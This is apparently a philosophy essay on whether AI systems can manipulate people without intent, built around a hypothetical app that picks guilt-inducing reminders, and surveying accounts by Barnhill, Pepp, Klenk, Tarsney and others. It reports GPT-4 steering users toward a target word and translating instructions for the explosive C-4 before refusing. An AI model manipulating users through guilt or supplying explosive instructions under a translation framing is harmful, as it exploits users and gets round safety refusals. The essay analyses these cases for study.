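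Ward and colleagues tried tests of this sort on GPT-4, a language model from 2023. In one, they instructed it to make the user say "banana". When the user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. It agreed when the user suggested a banana unprompted, but kept steering towards bananas when the user suggested an apple. The researchers then told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 wrote that it needed to get the user to say "monkey" first, and moved on to "banana" once the user had said it. By the behavioural definition, GPT-4 intended the user to say both words, with "monkey" as a means to "banana".

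Another test was less clear-cut. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the behavioural definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until it saw the name, much as Louis did not recognise his uncle. Or it may have known all along, and the mention of C-4 may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm. In that case, they say, the original help may have been intentional.

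Telling a language model that an outcome is guaranteed can therefore affect its behavior in other ways too. An agent told that its users already feel guilty might drop the reproach because the word "guilty" prompts it to be considerate. A more careful test would state the guarantee in several wordings and compare the results with those from messages that mention guilt without saying that the users already feel it. Even this test would show only that the agent had an intention in Ward's sense.

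### The dispute over beliefs and desires in language models

Intentions are usually thought to depend on beliefs and desires, and much of the recent philosophical work concerns these two states. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that language agents can have both under a wide range of theories. One is Jerry Fodor's theory, on which a belief is an inner representation that plays the right part in thought and action. A language agent's written notes seem to fit, since the agent stores them and uses them to decide what to do. Other theories require an agent to work internally as humans do, and the paper accepts that their supporters may deny that language agents have beliefs.

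*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from simple definitions. It defines a belief as a representation of what things are like and a desire as a representation of a state to bring about or a ranking of such states, and argues that many AI systems have both. These definitions may be too broad, because the optimising system's counts arguably represent how well each text works, and its program ranks high return rates above low ones. The language agent differs in that its representations seem to be about people and their feelings.

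The same paper reports the objection that a language model may contradict itself from one user to the next, and may be only a "stochastic parrot" that strings words together without understanding them. It answers with an argument by Levinstein and Herrmann, who think a model might well form beliefs because beliefs would help it predict text. They regard the question as largely empirical, and *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) supplies some evidence. It finds that treating early models as believers was not always useful, but that highly capable models behave coherently enough for people to predict what they do by attributing beliefs to them. It does not claim to settle what a system needs in order to have beliefs, and it warns against assuming that models form them as people do.

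Dennett would take that finding as strong evidence that the models have real beliefs. Searle could accept every result and still say that the models only behave as if they had beliefs, so more evidence of the same kind will not settle their disagreement.

Inconsistent behavior is a weaker objection to attributing short-lived aims to a machine than to attributing lasting beliefs to it. Irving doesn't need a stable character to manipulate Tonya on a particular afternoon. Similarly, if a language agent uses guilt to get people to return in one task but would act quite differently in another, it might still have that aim during the first task.

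*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that AI systems have the intentionality or agency that people attribute to them. It considers Grindrod's argument that a language model's words refer to things under Ruth Millikan's theory of language, which holds that words refer because of how they function. The paper argues that even if he is right, it does not follow that the model uses the words intentionally. In the reminder case, then, the word "guilt" in the language agent's plan may refer to guilt without anyone intending to cause it.

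*AI and World Models* (2026) denies that language models have any beliefs or feelings. It attributes the contrary impression to a human habit of assuming that anything that can hold a conversation has a mind. People do have this habit, and it makes their impressions unreliable, but they could have the same impression of a system that did have beliefs. The paper also endorses a chatbot's statement that it has no awareness or subjective intentions. That statement is weak evidence, because a model could have learnt to produce it in training whether or not it was true.

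The dispute is still open, but it matters more for some reasons for requiring intent than for others. If intent is required in order to exclude accidents, an aim in Ward's sense seems to be enough, since a language agent that writes a reproach as part of a plan has not made users feel guilty by accident. Such an aim is not enough if intent is required in order to find someone to blame, because people do not usually blame something merely for pursuing a goal.

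### Whether a machine can show too little concern

Having an aim is only half of Baron's requirement; the other half is having too little concern for the other person. Software may have no concern for its users, but as Jessica Pepp and colleagues point out, calling someone's concern insufficient presupposes that they owed some. An umbrella that turns inside out in the rain has no concern for its owner, but nobody thinks it should have any. The marketing manager and the developers who let the optimising system choose owe their users some thought about how the messages affect them, but the system itself owes users nothing.

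The language agent is a harder case because it can describe how a message will make people feel and follow an instruction not to exploit their guilt. It therefore makes some sense to say that one version of it treats users more considerately than another. But a lift that reopens its doors when somebody is in the way can also be called more considerate than one that doesn't, and the lift has no duty to passengers. Saying that the agent owes anyone concern implies that it can have moral obligations, which is a much larger claim than saying that it has aims.

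A defender of the third answer who accepts Baron's account can therefore allow that language agents have aims, even an aim of making people feel guilty, and still deny that they manipulate in the strict sense. Someone who follows Noggle cannot use this defence, because Noggle asks only whether the influencer is trying to lead the target astray by the influencer's own standards. Suppose the agent wrote in its plan that the users had no good reason to feel guilty but that guilt would bring them back. If those words express a real aim, the agent meets Noggle's requirement whether or not it owes anyone concern.

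## Definitions of manipulation that do without intent

Influence-based accounts define manipulation by what it does to the target. If such a definition works, nobody has to decide whether a language agent really has aims before calling it manipulative. In a 2014 chapter, the philosopher Anne Barnhill offered a definition of this kind, which does not mention what the influencer wants. She defined manipulation as directly influencing someone's beliefs, desires or emotions so that she falls short of ideals for belief, desire or emotion, in ways that are typically not in her self-interest or are unlikely to be in her interest in the present context.

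### Falling short of an ideal

Barnhill started from Noggle's idea that a manipulator tries to move someone's psychological levers away from their ideal settings, but objected in *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, a 2012 workshop draft, that his account covers too much. In one of her invented cases, an adviser wants an American president to approve torture and tells him that tough-looking decisions will get him re-elected. The president agrees because he wants to be re-elected. He may care far too much about his own career, but Barnhill does not think the adviser has manipulated him. In a companion case, the vice-president gets the same decision by flattering the president's insecure picture of himself as a tough man, and Barnhill does consider this manipulation. The vice-president is playing on a weakness, which she defines as a trait that tends to make people fall short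 of an ideal in ways that are typically bad for them.

Barnhill's 2012 definition required the influence to be intentional and, like Noggle's, used the manipulator's own ideals. Her 2014 version dropped the word "intentionally". She may have taken intent for granted, since nearly all her examples are about people who are trying to get something. But one example conflicts with Noggle's requirement. A father, Mike, keeps telling his daughter Janice that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes on holiday, until she feels so guilty that she cancels. In the 2014 version, which Klenk quotes in *(Online) Manipulation*, Mike sincerely thinks that she ought to feel extremely guilty. Noggle would have to say that he is not acting manipulatively. Barnhill thinks he plainly is, which makes sense only if the right amount of guilt does not depend on what Mike believes.

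A marketing manager who honestly believed that lapsed users should be ashamed would be in Mike's position. Barnhill's 2014 definition also applies unchanged to the optimising system. Text B makes users feel guiltier than they have reason to, and people who act on excessive guilt usually act somewhat against their own interests.

The definition does not cover everything that people call manipulation. Barnhill set aside cases in which someone changes the target's situation so that giving in becomes sensible. In her example, a parent who wants to go camping calls out to the children to ask who else does. They cheer, and the other parent agrees rather than disappoint them. An optimising system could do something similar by prompting lapsed users' friends to write to them, so that somebody really was waiting for an answer. Those users would have a good reason to return and need not fall short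 of any ideal, but some might still feel that the app had manipulated them.

### Manipulation without a manipulator

In another 2014 chapter, Allen Wood wrote that markets and advertising can involve "manipulation without a manipulator". Suppose fifty firms sell skin cream, each wanting only to outsell its rivals, and their advertisements together make many people ashamed of ordinary skin. No firm intended this or could have caused it alone. On Wood's view, the customers may still be victims of manipulation.

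People can be manipulated even when they know what is going on. Klenk describes Zaire, an expert in online advertising who has never planned to have children. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows why they are appearing, yet she begins to doubt her decision. Wood thought that manipulation without deception was "more appalling than reassuring".

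Benn and Lazar (2021), in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, take a similar approach to AI systems that use personal data to shape behaviour. They argue that objections about privacy, exploitation and manipulation are each stronger as complaints about social structures than as complaints about how one party treats another. Social structures may be the right place to look for the harm in an advertising market. But they affect people's feelings in many ways, and if manipulation does not require a manipulator, it is not obvious which of these effects count as manipulation.

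### The mud and the stranger

Pepp, Sterken and colleagues (2022) use accidents in *Manipulative Machines* to show that influence-based accounts count too much as manipulation. Someone walking along a street mistakes some mud for a crack in the pavement. The mud has caused her to form a false belief, and false beliefs are not usually in anyone's interest, but the mud has not manipulated her.

Their other case, the stranger who looks like Daniel's former partner, is a more serious problem for Barnhill. Daniel's desire to get drunk falls short of any plausible ideal and, only three months after he stopped drinking, is clearly against his interests. Barnhill could appeal to the word "directly", but the stranger's face seems to affect Daniel about as directly as text B affects a lapsed user. She could also put "intentionally" back into the definition, but that would exclude the optimising system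 along with the mud and the stranger.

Pepp and colleagues instead propose an explanatory condition, under which a feature or behaviour manipulates people only if it is present partly because it tends to influence them in a particular objectionable way. The Cardiff University post summarising their proposal describes this influence as bypassing people's rational decision-making.

The condition easily excludes both accidents. The mud is on the pavement because of rain and dirty boots, and it would be there even if everyone recognised it as mud. The stranger's face would look the same however Daniel reacted to it. The case would be different if a dating app showed Daniel photographs of people who look like his former partner because he lingers over them, since his reaction would then be part of the reason the app showed them.

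The condition also avoids the dispute over Joan, whose extravagant gifts make her relatives feel guilty. She meets the condition if she keeps giving partly because the gifts have that effect, whether or not she knows this about herself. Applying the condition doesn't require deciding whether a motive she has hidden from herself is an intention.

In the reminder case, the optimising system sends text B to nearly everyone because text B brought more people back, and the stipulated reason is that it made them feel guilty. Text B's tendency to cause guilt is therefore part of why users keep receiving it, even though the system has no representation of guilt and so could not intend to cause it.

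The first thousand people who received text B are a harder case. The system sent it to them to compare two texts, before it had evidence about which would work better. The condition therefore seems to fail for these users, although they read the same words and felt the same guilt as later recipients. One reply is that the behaviour to be explained is the whole practice of sending text B, which soon came to depend on the text's effect. Another is that the text generator may have learnt to write such messages from older reminders, which marketers had kept because they worked. In that case, the effect of guilt on earlier customers would help to explain why text B existed.

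Under this condition, how a message works also matters more than how many people it brings back. If users had returned out of curiosity about their friends, any guilt they felt would have been a side effect and would not have helped keep text B in use.

Pepp and colleagues offer the condition as necessary for manipulation, but not sufficient. Two more of Barnhill's examples show why it could not be sufficient. A woman selling her house bakes cookies before a viewing because the smell will make buyers more inclined to make an offer. A bakery worker puts fresh cookies in an open window because the smell will bring in passers-by. In both cases the smell is there because of its effect on people, but Barnhill calls only the seller manipulative. The difference is presumably that a delicious smell is a reason to buy cookies but not a house. To separate the two cases, a full definition needs something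 like Barnhill's ideals as well as the explanatory condition.

The condition limits Wood's idea. Advertisements that make people ashamed of their skin will spread if the firms that use them outsell the others, so the shame helps to explain why such advertisements are common. The closure of a much-loved shop may also make people miserable, but their misery does not explain why it closed.

### Manipulation by animals

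Biologists use "manipulation" for influence that nobody intends. In a 1978 paper, Richard Dawkins and John Krebs argued that animal signals are better thought of as ways of manipulating other animals than as ways of informing them. The animals don't need to plan anything. An anglerfish, for example, has a lure that smaller fish mistake for food. It has the lure because ancestors with more convincing lures ate better and left more offspring. Natural selection plays the same role here as intention does in a human fraud, since it explains why the lure exists by its effect on the victims.

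The optimising system works in a similar way. The text generator supplies variants, as mutation does, and the return rate determines which ones are kept. One difference is that the success of text B benefits the company, not the software. But in both cases a process without foresight has found something that works on its targets and kept it because it works.

The comparison gives the explanatory condition only limited support. In the biological sense, an animal can manipulate another without leaving it worse off, and the word expresses no criticism. The 1978 paper therefore shows that "manipulation" can have a useful technical sense that doesn't require intent, but not that the everyday word already has that sense, just as talk of "selfish" genes doesn't show that ordinary selfishness requires no self.

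### Choosing a more useful concept

Pepp and colleagues do not need to claim that it does. They tentatively favour an ameliorative analysis, which means asking which concept would best serve our legitimate purposes instead of which concept we now have. They suggest that people should change their concept of manipulation to make better sense of what machines do.

One purpose of such a concept is to pick out repeatable sources of bad influence. Once somebody sweeps up the mud, the problem is gone. If the developers delete text B, however, the optimising system will keep testing new texts and may well settle on another that makes people feel guilty, because it still rewards whatever brings them back. A concept that includes the explanatory condition groups the system with the manager and Joan, since all three will probably continue until somebody changes what sustains their behaviour.

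Another purpose is to spare regulators from having to judge anyone's inner states. To prove intent, a regulator has to find out what the developers were thinking, or even whether software can think. Under the explanatory condition, it has to find out why the app keeps sending a message. This may also be difficult, since return rates do not show that guilt brought users back. But the regulator could survey users, or compare text B with a message that mentions the friends without accusing anyone of leaving them. No comparable experiment would show whether a developer meant to make people feel guilty.

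This approach separates manipulating people from being responsible for it. According to the Cardiff University post, the algorithm is the manipulator, but companies must take proper precautions before they release it. Similarly, when a dog bites a visitor, its owner can be responsible.

Dropping intent from the definition might make the concept of manipulation less useful for some other purposes, though. When a woman discovers that her friend has been manipulating her, much of what she learns concerns the friend's intentions, and she may decide to end the friendship. If the word also covered processes that have no intentions, she would need to say more to make the same complaint.

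A defender of the intent requirement could also accept everything Pepp and colleagues say about regulators, but propose giving regulators a new term instead of changing the meaning of "manipulation". This seems a strong reply, because an argument about which concept people should have cannot show that they are wrong about the one they do have. Likewise, the oddness of apologising for unintentional manipulation does not refute Pepp and colleagues, because it is evidence about the present concept, which they propose to change. The remaining disagreement is largely a practical one about whether one broad word or two narrower ones would do more good.

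### Klenk's carelessness account

Klenk objects to defining manipulation by how its target responds. In *(Online) Manipulation*, he criticises the view that manipulation must be successfully hidden. On that view, a car salesman who appeals to a customer's pride has not manipulated him if the customer sees through it, even though the salesman would have done exactly the same to a less alert customer. He adds that such a definition encourages governments to educate potential victims when they ought to be restraining manipulators.

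A similar objection applies to Barnhill's definition. Of every thousand people who receive text B, 840 do not return, and some of them presumably feel no guilt. On her definition, the app has not manipulated those people. Pepp and colleagues have a better answer, because a message can tend to make people feel guilty even if it does not affect everyone who reads it.

Klenk's own account starts with the influencer. He has stated it in several versions, beginning with Klenk, in *Digital Well-Being and Manipulation Online*. In *(Online) Manipulation* he holds that someone acts manipulatively if and only if two conditions are met:

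- The influencer aims to get the target to do, think or feel something by some method.
- The influencer disregards whether that method shows the target any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

Klenk at first called this disregard "carelessness". He came to prefer "indifference", as he explains in *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation* (Klenk, 2023), because "carelessness" misleadingly suggests that manipulators are sloppy. Many manipulators plan carefully, but they are indifferent to whether their method helps the target to see reasons.

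The best example for Klenk's account is Gorin's politician, who gives voters good arguments for protecting the environment only because good arguments will win her the election. The voters may end up with true beliefs and sensible priorities, so Barnhill's definition gives no grounds for calling this manipulation. Klenk can say that the politician aims at votes, would have used something other than arguments if it had worked better, and showed the voters some reasons only by luck.

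Other results of Klenk's account are less attractive. Klenk says that a mother who promises her son chocolate if he goes to bed is acting manipulatively, because the promise is not meant to show him why he should sleep. He says the same of a school board that puts healthy food where pupils are more likely to choose it. He can say this because he does not treat manipulation as wrong by definition. He also accepts that his account may count more actions as manipulative than people would expect. But many people use the word as a criticism, and they will want to know what the mother did wrong.

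To meet the first condition, software must have an aim. In 2020 Klenk identified a system's aim by its utility function, the quantity its programmers built it to maximise. He later replaced intentions with functions. Cardiff University's post *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024) suggests that a recommender system "wants" people to stay on a site only metaphorically, but that the metaphor reflects a literal fact about what the system optimises for. Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, applies the same idea to websites that make it hard to cancel a subscription. Such a design has the function of keeping customers locked in, even if no individual or group intended that result.

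The optimising system in the reminder case has an aim in this sense, because its function is to raise the number of people who return. It chooses between texts regardless of whether they give users a reason to come back. On Klenk's account, then, it seems to manipulate the users who receive text B.

Unfortunately, the system would also have manipulated them if text A had won. "You have two new messages" gives people a good reason to open the app, but the system would have sent it only for its return rate, just as Gorin's politician gives good arguments only to win votes. Klenk discusses a real example. The nutrition app Cronometer emailed new customers to say that most people who log an activity in their first week keep using the app. This gives customers a reason to log something. Klenk allows that the company may have meant to give them one, but says that if the emails were simply the most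 reliable way of getting people to act, the aim was to find what worked.

An accurate notice of two messages hardly seems to be manipulation just because a program chose it for the wrong reason. The verdict on the politician is more convincing because she is pretending to care about something, whereas text A involves no pretence. Klenk could add that the users who receive text A have suffered no wrong, since in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* he treats being manipulated separately, as behaviour that an injustice explains. This would soften the verdict on text A, but his definition would still put text A and text B in the same category.

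Klenk recognises a version of this problem in *Rethinking Manipulation*, where he describes avoiding an overly broad category of manipulative AI as a key challenge. He suggests comparing the method an influencer chose with the one it would have chosen if it had aimed to reveal reasons. This works well for the reminder case. Someone who wanted to give users a reason to return would have sent text A, so a system that sent text A passes, while the choice of text B shows that some other aim determined the method. But the politician also passes, because a sincere environmentalist would have given the voters the same arguments. A different test, which fits Klenk's earlier writing, asks whether the influencer would have used the same method if that method had revealed no reasons. The politician fails this test, but so does a system that sends text A, so neither test fails the politician while passing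 that system.

### Disregarding reasons and failing to track them

A further question is whether the optimising system can disregard reasons at all. Someone who disregards a warning could have paid attention to it. A pocket calculator takes no account of spelling, but it would be odd to say that it disregards spelling, because it could not take spelling into account.

Klenk (2020) argues that software probably cannot grasp reasons. A program may learn that users aged 25 to 30 are often interested in travel and like new experiences, and use these correlations to predict what will excite them. But a person's reasons are not simply whatever she tends to do or want. If software cannot grasp reasons, it cannot aim to reveal them, so Klenk concludes that there are grounds to suspect that its interactions with people are necessarily manipulative.

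That conclusion depends on treating an inability as a kind of disregard. Klenk's more recent wording avoids the difficulty by requiring only that the aim of revealing reasons does not explain the choice of method, which can be true of a system that has no attitude to reasons. The 2023 paper is less clear. It says that only the manipulator's motives matter, and describes a recommender system as something that people use manipulatively, which suggests that the relevant motives belong to people.

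The recent wording has its own problem. A speed bump's function is to make drivers slow down, and it works through the threat of a jolt, whether or not drivers understand why they should. No feature of the jolt is there to explain the danger that speeding poses to children crossing the road. If a function is enough for an aim, and the absence of a certain explanation is enough for indifference, the speed bump appears to manipulate drivers. Klenk might accept this, since he lets manipulation include some coercion, but most people would take it as a sign that the definition no longer captured what they were worried about.

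"Disregard" is better reserved for systems that could have taken reasons into account, and the optimising system merely fails to track them. Suppose the developers added a second score for how much information each text gives users about what is waiting in the app, but gave that score no weight. The system would then have the relevant information and ignore it, but the developers would have made that decision. A language agent might itself write that text B gives people no real reason to return, note that text A does, and choose text B anyway because more people will respond to it. "Disregard" is a natural word for this, but the agent now looks much more like something with intentions, so the case does little to show that manipulation can occur without them.

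### Careless designers

Someone who doubts that software can disregard anything may look for the carelessness in its designers. The developers in the reminder case could have thought about whether their messages gave people reasons to return, and they didn't. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk says that indifference may explain what a web designer does more accurately than any intention to mislead or harm users. He had earlier suggested that manipulation might have several layers, with the creators using the software to influence people.

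On this version, the optimising system is manipulative because of how people made it, so we don't need to settle whether it has a state of mind. This version also directs attention to the people who can do something about the problem. But it matters what kind of carelessness is necessary. Suppose the developers had tried to exclude texts that offer users no reason to return, but had made an elementary programming mistake that let text B through. They would have been negligent, but not careless in Klenk's original sense, which he distinguished from negligence and reserved for not even trying. They would have failed a standard that requires designers to take enough care, but met one that only requires them not to be indifferent, even though their users would still get text B.

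A careful designer also becomes harder to distinguish from a careful system as the number of messages grows. Developers can read two texts before sending them, but not a million texts that a language model has written for a million different people. To take care, they would have to build a check into the system. If the check worked, the system's choices would depend partly on whether a message gave its reader a reason to return. The designers' concern would then be part of how the system functions, and Klenk's functional account and the designer version would probably lead to the same verdict on it. The verdicts differ mainly when the check fails, or when the people who built it have left and nobody at the company remembers what it was for.

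### Tarsney's standard for generated content

In *Deception and manipulation in generative AI* (2025), Christian Tarsney also defines manipulation by its effect on the target. His purpose is narrower: to argue that content from AI systems should meet stricter standards than people usually apply to one another. On his account, a statement is manipulative if it leads the people it addresses away from the choices they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, meaning roughly if they had the relevant facts and the chance to think properly about them. The system does not have to intend anything for this definition to apply.

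Applying this to text B means asking whether a user would still endorse going back to the app if she knew how many friends really asked after her and why the app used those words. Many users would not. Some might be glad they returned, perhaps because they found a message from an old friend, and text B would not have led them away from a choice they would endorse. The verdict can therefore differ between users even when the text, the system and the guilt are the same.

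Tarsney's account concerns statements by AI systems, so the mud and the stranger are not counterexamples to it. Honest errors are a better test. Suppose a chatbot relies on an out-of-date page and tells a user who needs medicine that the pharmacy has closed for the day. She stays at home, though she would have gone out if she had known the truth. The chatbot's statement has led her away from the choice she would endorse, so it seems to be manipulative on this account. This looks wrong as an analysis of the everyday word, but it is easier to defend as a standard for what companies may let their systems tell people, because the user has missed her medicine whatever the cause of the error.

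None of these definitions is generally accepted, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, as revised in March 2026, implies that there is not yet a fully worked-out theory of manipulation. The table below applies the definitions to the reminder case and two variations on it. The results for Pepp and colleagues depend on combining their explanatory condition with an account of objectionable influence such as Barnhill's.

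| Account | The system settles on text B | The system settles on text A | Text B slips past careful developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barnhill (2014) | Manipulation of users who feel too guilty | Not manipulation | Same as for text B |
| Pepp and colleagues | Manipulation, at least once the trial is over | Not manipulation | Manipulation |
| Klenk, with aims as functions | Manipulation | Manipulation | Manipulation, unless the developers' check counts as part of the system |
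| Carelessness in the designers | Manipulation | Unclear: careless designers, harmless text | Not manipulation |
| Tarsney (2025) | Manipulation of users who would not endorse returning | Rarely manipulation | Same as for text B |

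## Calling machines manipulative as loose talk

Someone who finds none of these definitions convincing can still call an app manipulative. In *Manipulative Machines*, Pepp and colleagues describe a "dismissive" view, on which it matters little whether machines literally manipulate people, as long as classifying them as manipulators helps us make sense of our dealings with them. On this view, someone who calls a machine manipulative is speaking loosely and does not claim that it manipulates in the strict sense.

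The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry cites their chapter for the looser sense of "manipulate", but the dismissive view is only one of three options they compare. The second, which they call conservative, slightly changes existing influence-based theories to cover machines. They tentatively prefer the third, the ameliorative analysis.

### A crime scene that suggests a crime

Pepp and colleagues compare loose talk about machines with saying that a crime scene "suggests" a crime. Suppose a detective finds a forced window and an empty jewellery box, and says that the room suggests a burglary. The room has not put the idea forward, as a colleague might. The detective and her listeners know this, and nobody would correct her. In the same way, a user who says that the reminder app manipulates her may be telling her friends something useful about the app even if it has no aims.

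The comparison with a detective who says that a room "suggests" a burglary shows that a word for something people do can be informative about things without minds. But it gives the dismissive view only limited support, because this use of "suggest" has an established standard. A room suggests a burglary only if its contents are evidence of one, so the detective can be wrong. There is no settled standard for calling software manipulative. If two users disagree about whether an app manipulates people, they cannot settle the matter by examining the app until they agree on what to look for. Once they agree, they have defined a second sense of the word, which the dismissive view was supposed to make unnecessary.

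Two kinds of speaker might take this approach. The first believes that machines cannot manipulate in the strict sense, perhaps because she accepts Baron's requirement and thinks that software has no aims, but she still finds the description useful. The second has no opinion about what manipulation strictly is and sees no need for one. If a lapsed user asks whether text B really manipulated the user, the first will say no, and the second will say that the answer doesn't matter. Good evidence that language agents have aims would force the first to admit that some of what she had regarded as loose talk might have been true all along, but it would not require the second to retract anything.

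The encyclopedia's third answer fits only someone who thinks that manipulation proper requires intent. It is also harder to be indifferent to the definition when discussing people. If the marketing manager protests that she never manipulated anybody, we can't reply that the definition is unimportant, because she is denying a serious accusation.

Loose talk is different from shorthand. A tenant who says that a letter threatened him may be using shorthand for a literal accusation against his landlord. In the Cardiff University post, Pepp's group considers whether people who call an algorithm manipulative are likewise speaking imprecisely about its designers. The group rejects this reading because the designers may not have intended the result, as in the reminder case.

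### Predicting what a system will do

Loose talk can help people predict a system by treating it as if it had a mind, much as Dennett's chess player treated the computer. A speaker who calls a system "manipulative" for this purpose is committed to the claim that it behaves in some important respect as a manipulator would. That claim could turn out to be false, but it doesn't commit her to any view of how the system comes to behave that way.

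In the reminder case, a user who thinks the app is manipulative will expect it to try to make her feel guilty. When a message says that her friends keep asking about her, she will check whether any of them has written before feeling bad. This precaution is sensible, and it works even though the optimising system has no concept of guilt.

Other predictions fail. A human manipulator who realises that his target has seen through him may become more subtle, or leave her alone for a while. The optimising system won't react to her in either way, because it only measures how many people come back. Even a fairly ruthless manipulator might hold off if she had just been bereaved, but the system will not.

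The prediction about guilt can also fail. Suppose that users grow tired of text B and its return rate falls from 16 to 8 per cent, while text A still brings back 10 per cent. If the system has only these two texts and continues to test both, it will switch to text A, "You have two new messages". Someone who pictures a manipulator determined to make people feel guilty would instead expect a harsher reproach. It is more accurate to think of the system as wanting people back by any available means. Calling it "manipulative" predicts its behaviour well only while guilt works better than the alternatives.

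More of the predictions one would make about a manipulative person hold for a language agent that writes plans about its users' feelings. If a user has told it that she missed a friend's wedding, one could reasonably expect its next reminder to mention the wedding. The word "manipulative" therefore supports different predictions about the two systems, and a speaker has to know something about how each works to tell which predictions are reliable.

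### Bringing a system under criticism

People also use loose talk to bring machines under criticism and regulation. They already know how to object to manipulation, so calling an app manipulative gives them a familiar way to object to the app. This commits the speaker to claiming that the app's influence has some of the features that make manipulation between people objectionable, and that these features call for a similar response.

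Text B has such features, since it exaggerates how much the user's friends have missed her and brings her back through guilt. Whether or not the software has a mind, we can safely conclude that the company should stop sending this text and that somebody should read whatever text wins next, and a regulator might also have reason to ask how the app chooses its messages.

It makes no sense, though, for the user to say "It owes me an apology", because someone who apologises admits to having done wrong and takes responsibility for it. The app could display the words "We're sorry we upset you", but the optimising system would treat them as text C and keep sending them if they brought enough people back. For similar reasons, it makes no sense for the user to forgive the system or feel betrayed by it. The company may well owe her an apology, but to show this she needs to know what its staff did or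 neglected to do, and she can't learn that by loosely calling the app "manipulative".

Loose talk could even help the company avoid blame. In *Can a Robot Lie?*, Kneer (2021) warns that people who blame robots for lying may put too little blame on those who use robots for deceptive marketing or political smear campaigns. He reports that he and a colleague, Stuart, found this effect in experiments. A user who complains that "the app manipulated me" may need to add that the company let it happen.

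A word that helps us predict what a machine will do may be useless for criticising its influence, and vice versa. If the developers remove the optimising system and program the app to send text B every Friday, we can predict what the app will do without imagining that it has a mind, but text B is as open to criticism as before. If the optimising system had selected text A, thinking of the system as wanting people back would still help us predict its behaviour, but there would be little to criticise in the message.

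### How far to extend the talk

Pepp and colleagues have their own doubts about this approach. One is that we can't know in advance how far to extend loose talk of manipulation, which they illustrate with a tobacco company. We could call several things about such a company manipulative. People at the company approve its advertisements, and at least some of them know what the advertisements are meant to do. The company as a whole has policies that may not match what any one employee wants. Its cigarettes contain nicotine, which keeps smokers buying whether or not anybody intends it.

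A smoker who is trying to quit might find it helpful to think of the cigarette as manipulative. She would then expect to come up with persuasive reasons for having one more, and would be readier to distrust them. A campaigner against tobacco companies might find the same description harmful, because it draws attention away from the people who sell cigarettes. Someone with a definition of manipulation can at least try to work out whether a cigarette meets it. Someone who dismisses the description as loose talk can only ask whether it is useful, and the smoker and the campaigner will give different answers.

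Pepp and colleagues also allow that loose talk might prove unhelpful. If people called every engaging product manipulative, calling text B manipulative would no longer warn anyone about it. People might also take the word too seriously and start trying to reason with their apps. The dismissive view recommends loose talk only because it is useful, so that recommendation would lose its justification if either problem became common.

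### Soft and hard bullshit

Another way to apply an unflattering word to machines is to divide its meaning by intent. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" for speech by people who do not care whether what they say is true. In the transcript *Distinction Between Soft Bullshit and Hard Bullshit*, James Humphries explains a distinction that he, Michael Townsen Hicks and Joe Slater have applied to ChatGPT. On their account, anything said or written without regard for the truth is bullshit. It is hard bullshit if the speaker also tries to deceive the audience about what they are up to, as when a student who has not done the reading tries to sound like someone who has, and soft bullshit otherwise. Humphries says that the distinction "ultimately comes down to intentions or lack thereof".

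People can produce soft bullshit too. In one of Frankfurt's examples, Fania Pascal told Wittgenstein that she felt like a dog that had been run over. She presumably did not know how such a dog feels, but it is hard to believe she was trying to deceive him about what she knew.

Humphries and his colleagues argue that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it does not intend to tell the truth. If it has some, its design directs them towards sounding like a person rather than telling the truth. They can therefore criticise what the chatbot writes without settling whether it has intentions. They admit that whether it also produces hard bullshit depends on disputed views about minds and meaning.

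Manipulation could be divided in a similar way. Text B would be soft manipulation if the optimising system chose it and hard manipulation if the manager did. But calling soft manipulation "manipulation" would not be loose talk. Humphries and his colleagues count soft bullshit as real bullshit because their general definition does not require intent to deceive. Soft manipulation would likewise be real manipulation, so anyone who thinks manipulation proper requires intent could not adopt this division as it stands. The division would also need a general definition based on what soft and hard manipulation have in common. If that was a lack of regard for people's reasons, the definition would be very close to Klenk's account.

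It would also share a problem with Klenk's account. David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan object that the definition of soft bullshit applies to everything a language model writes. Suppose a philosopher asks a chatbot for a severe referee's report on her draft, and the report points out real flaws that she had missed. Most people would call the report helpful. Humphries and his colleagues accept that a chatbot is bullshitting even when it is right, just as Klenk's definition seems to count text A as manipulation. A loose talker can avoid this result by not calling text A manipulative, but she has no rule for when to withhold the word.

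The case for "bullshit" also relies on the two uses of loose talk. Humphries and his colleagues prefer it to "hallucination", the usual term for a chatbot's false statements, partly because they think it leads to better predictions. An engineer who believes that a chatbot is hallucinating may try to fix it by connecting it to accurate sources, an approach they thought had worked poorly. They also repeat a warning that "hallucination" lets companies blame the model for errors that are the companies' responsibility. The argument about prediction rests on the chatbots of 2023, so it could go out of date. If good sources make a newer model much more accurate, "bullshit" will be a worse guide to that model than it was to earlier ones.

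### Whether people mean it literally

The detective's remark causes no confusion because everyone understands that rooms do not make suggestions. Calling machines manipulative is riskier if listeners take it literally. The most relevant experiments are about lying, deception and knowledge, so they provide only indirect evidence about manipulation.

Kneer recruited 399 people in the United States online and analysed the answers of the 333 who passed his checks. Each read one version of a story about Ken, a receptionist at a London hotel. A guest asks to see the manager. Ken thinks the manager is in her office and does not want to be disturbed, so he tells the guest that she is not in the hotel. In half the versions Ken is an experienced employee, and in the others he is an advanced robot that can make its own decisions. The versions also differ in whether Ken's statement is false or happens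 to be true because the manager has gone out without his knowledge.

When the statement was false, 92 per cent of participants said that Ken had lied, whether Ken was a human or a robot. When it was accidentally true, 75 per cent said that the human had lied and 64 per cent said that the robot had. That difference was not statistically significant, but only 143 people read these versions, so the experiment could easily have missed a real gap of ten or twenty percentage points. Participants also blamed the robot about as much as the human on a scale from 1 to 7.

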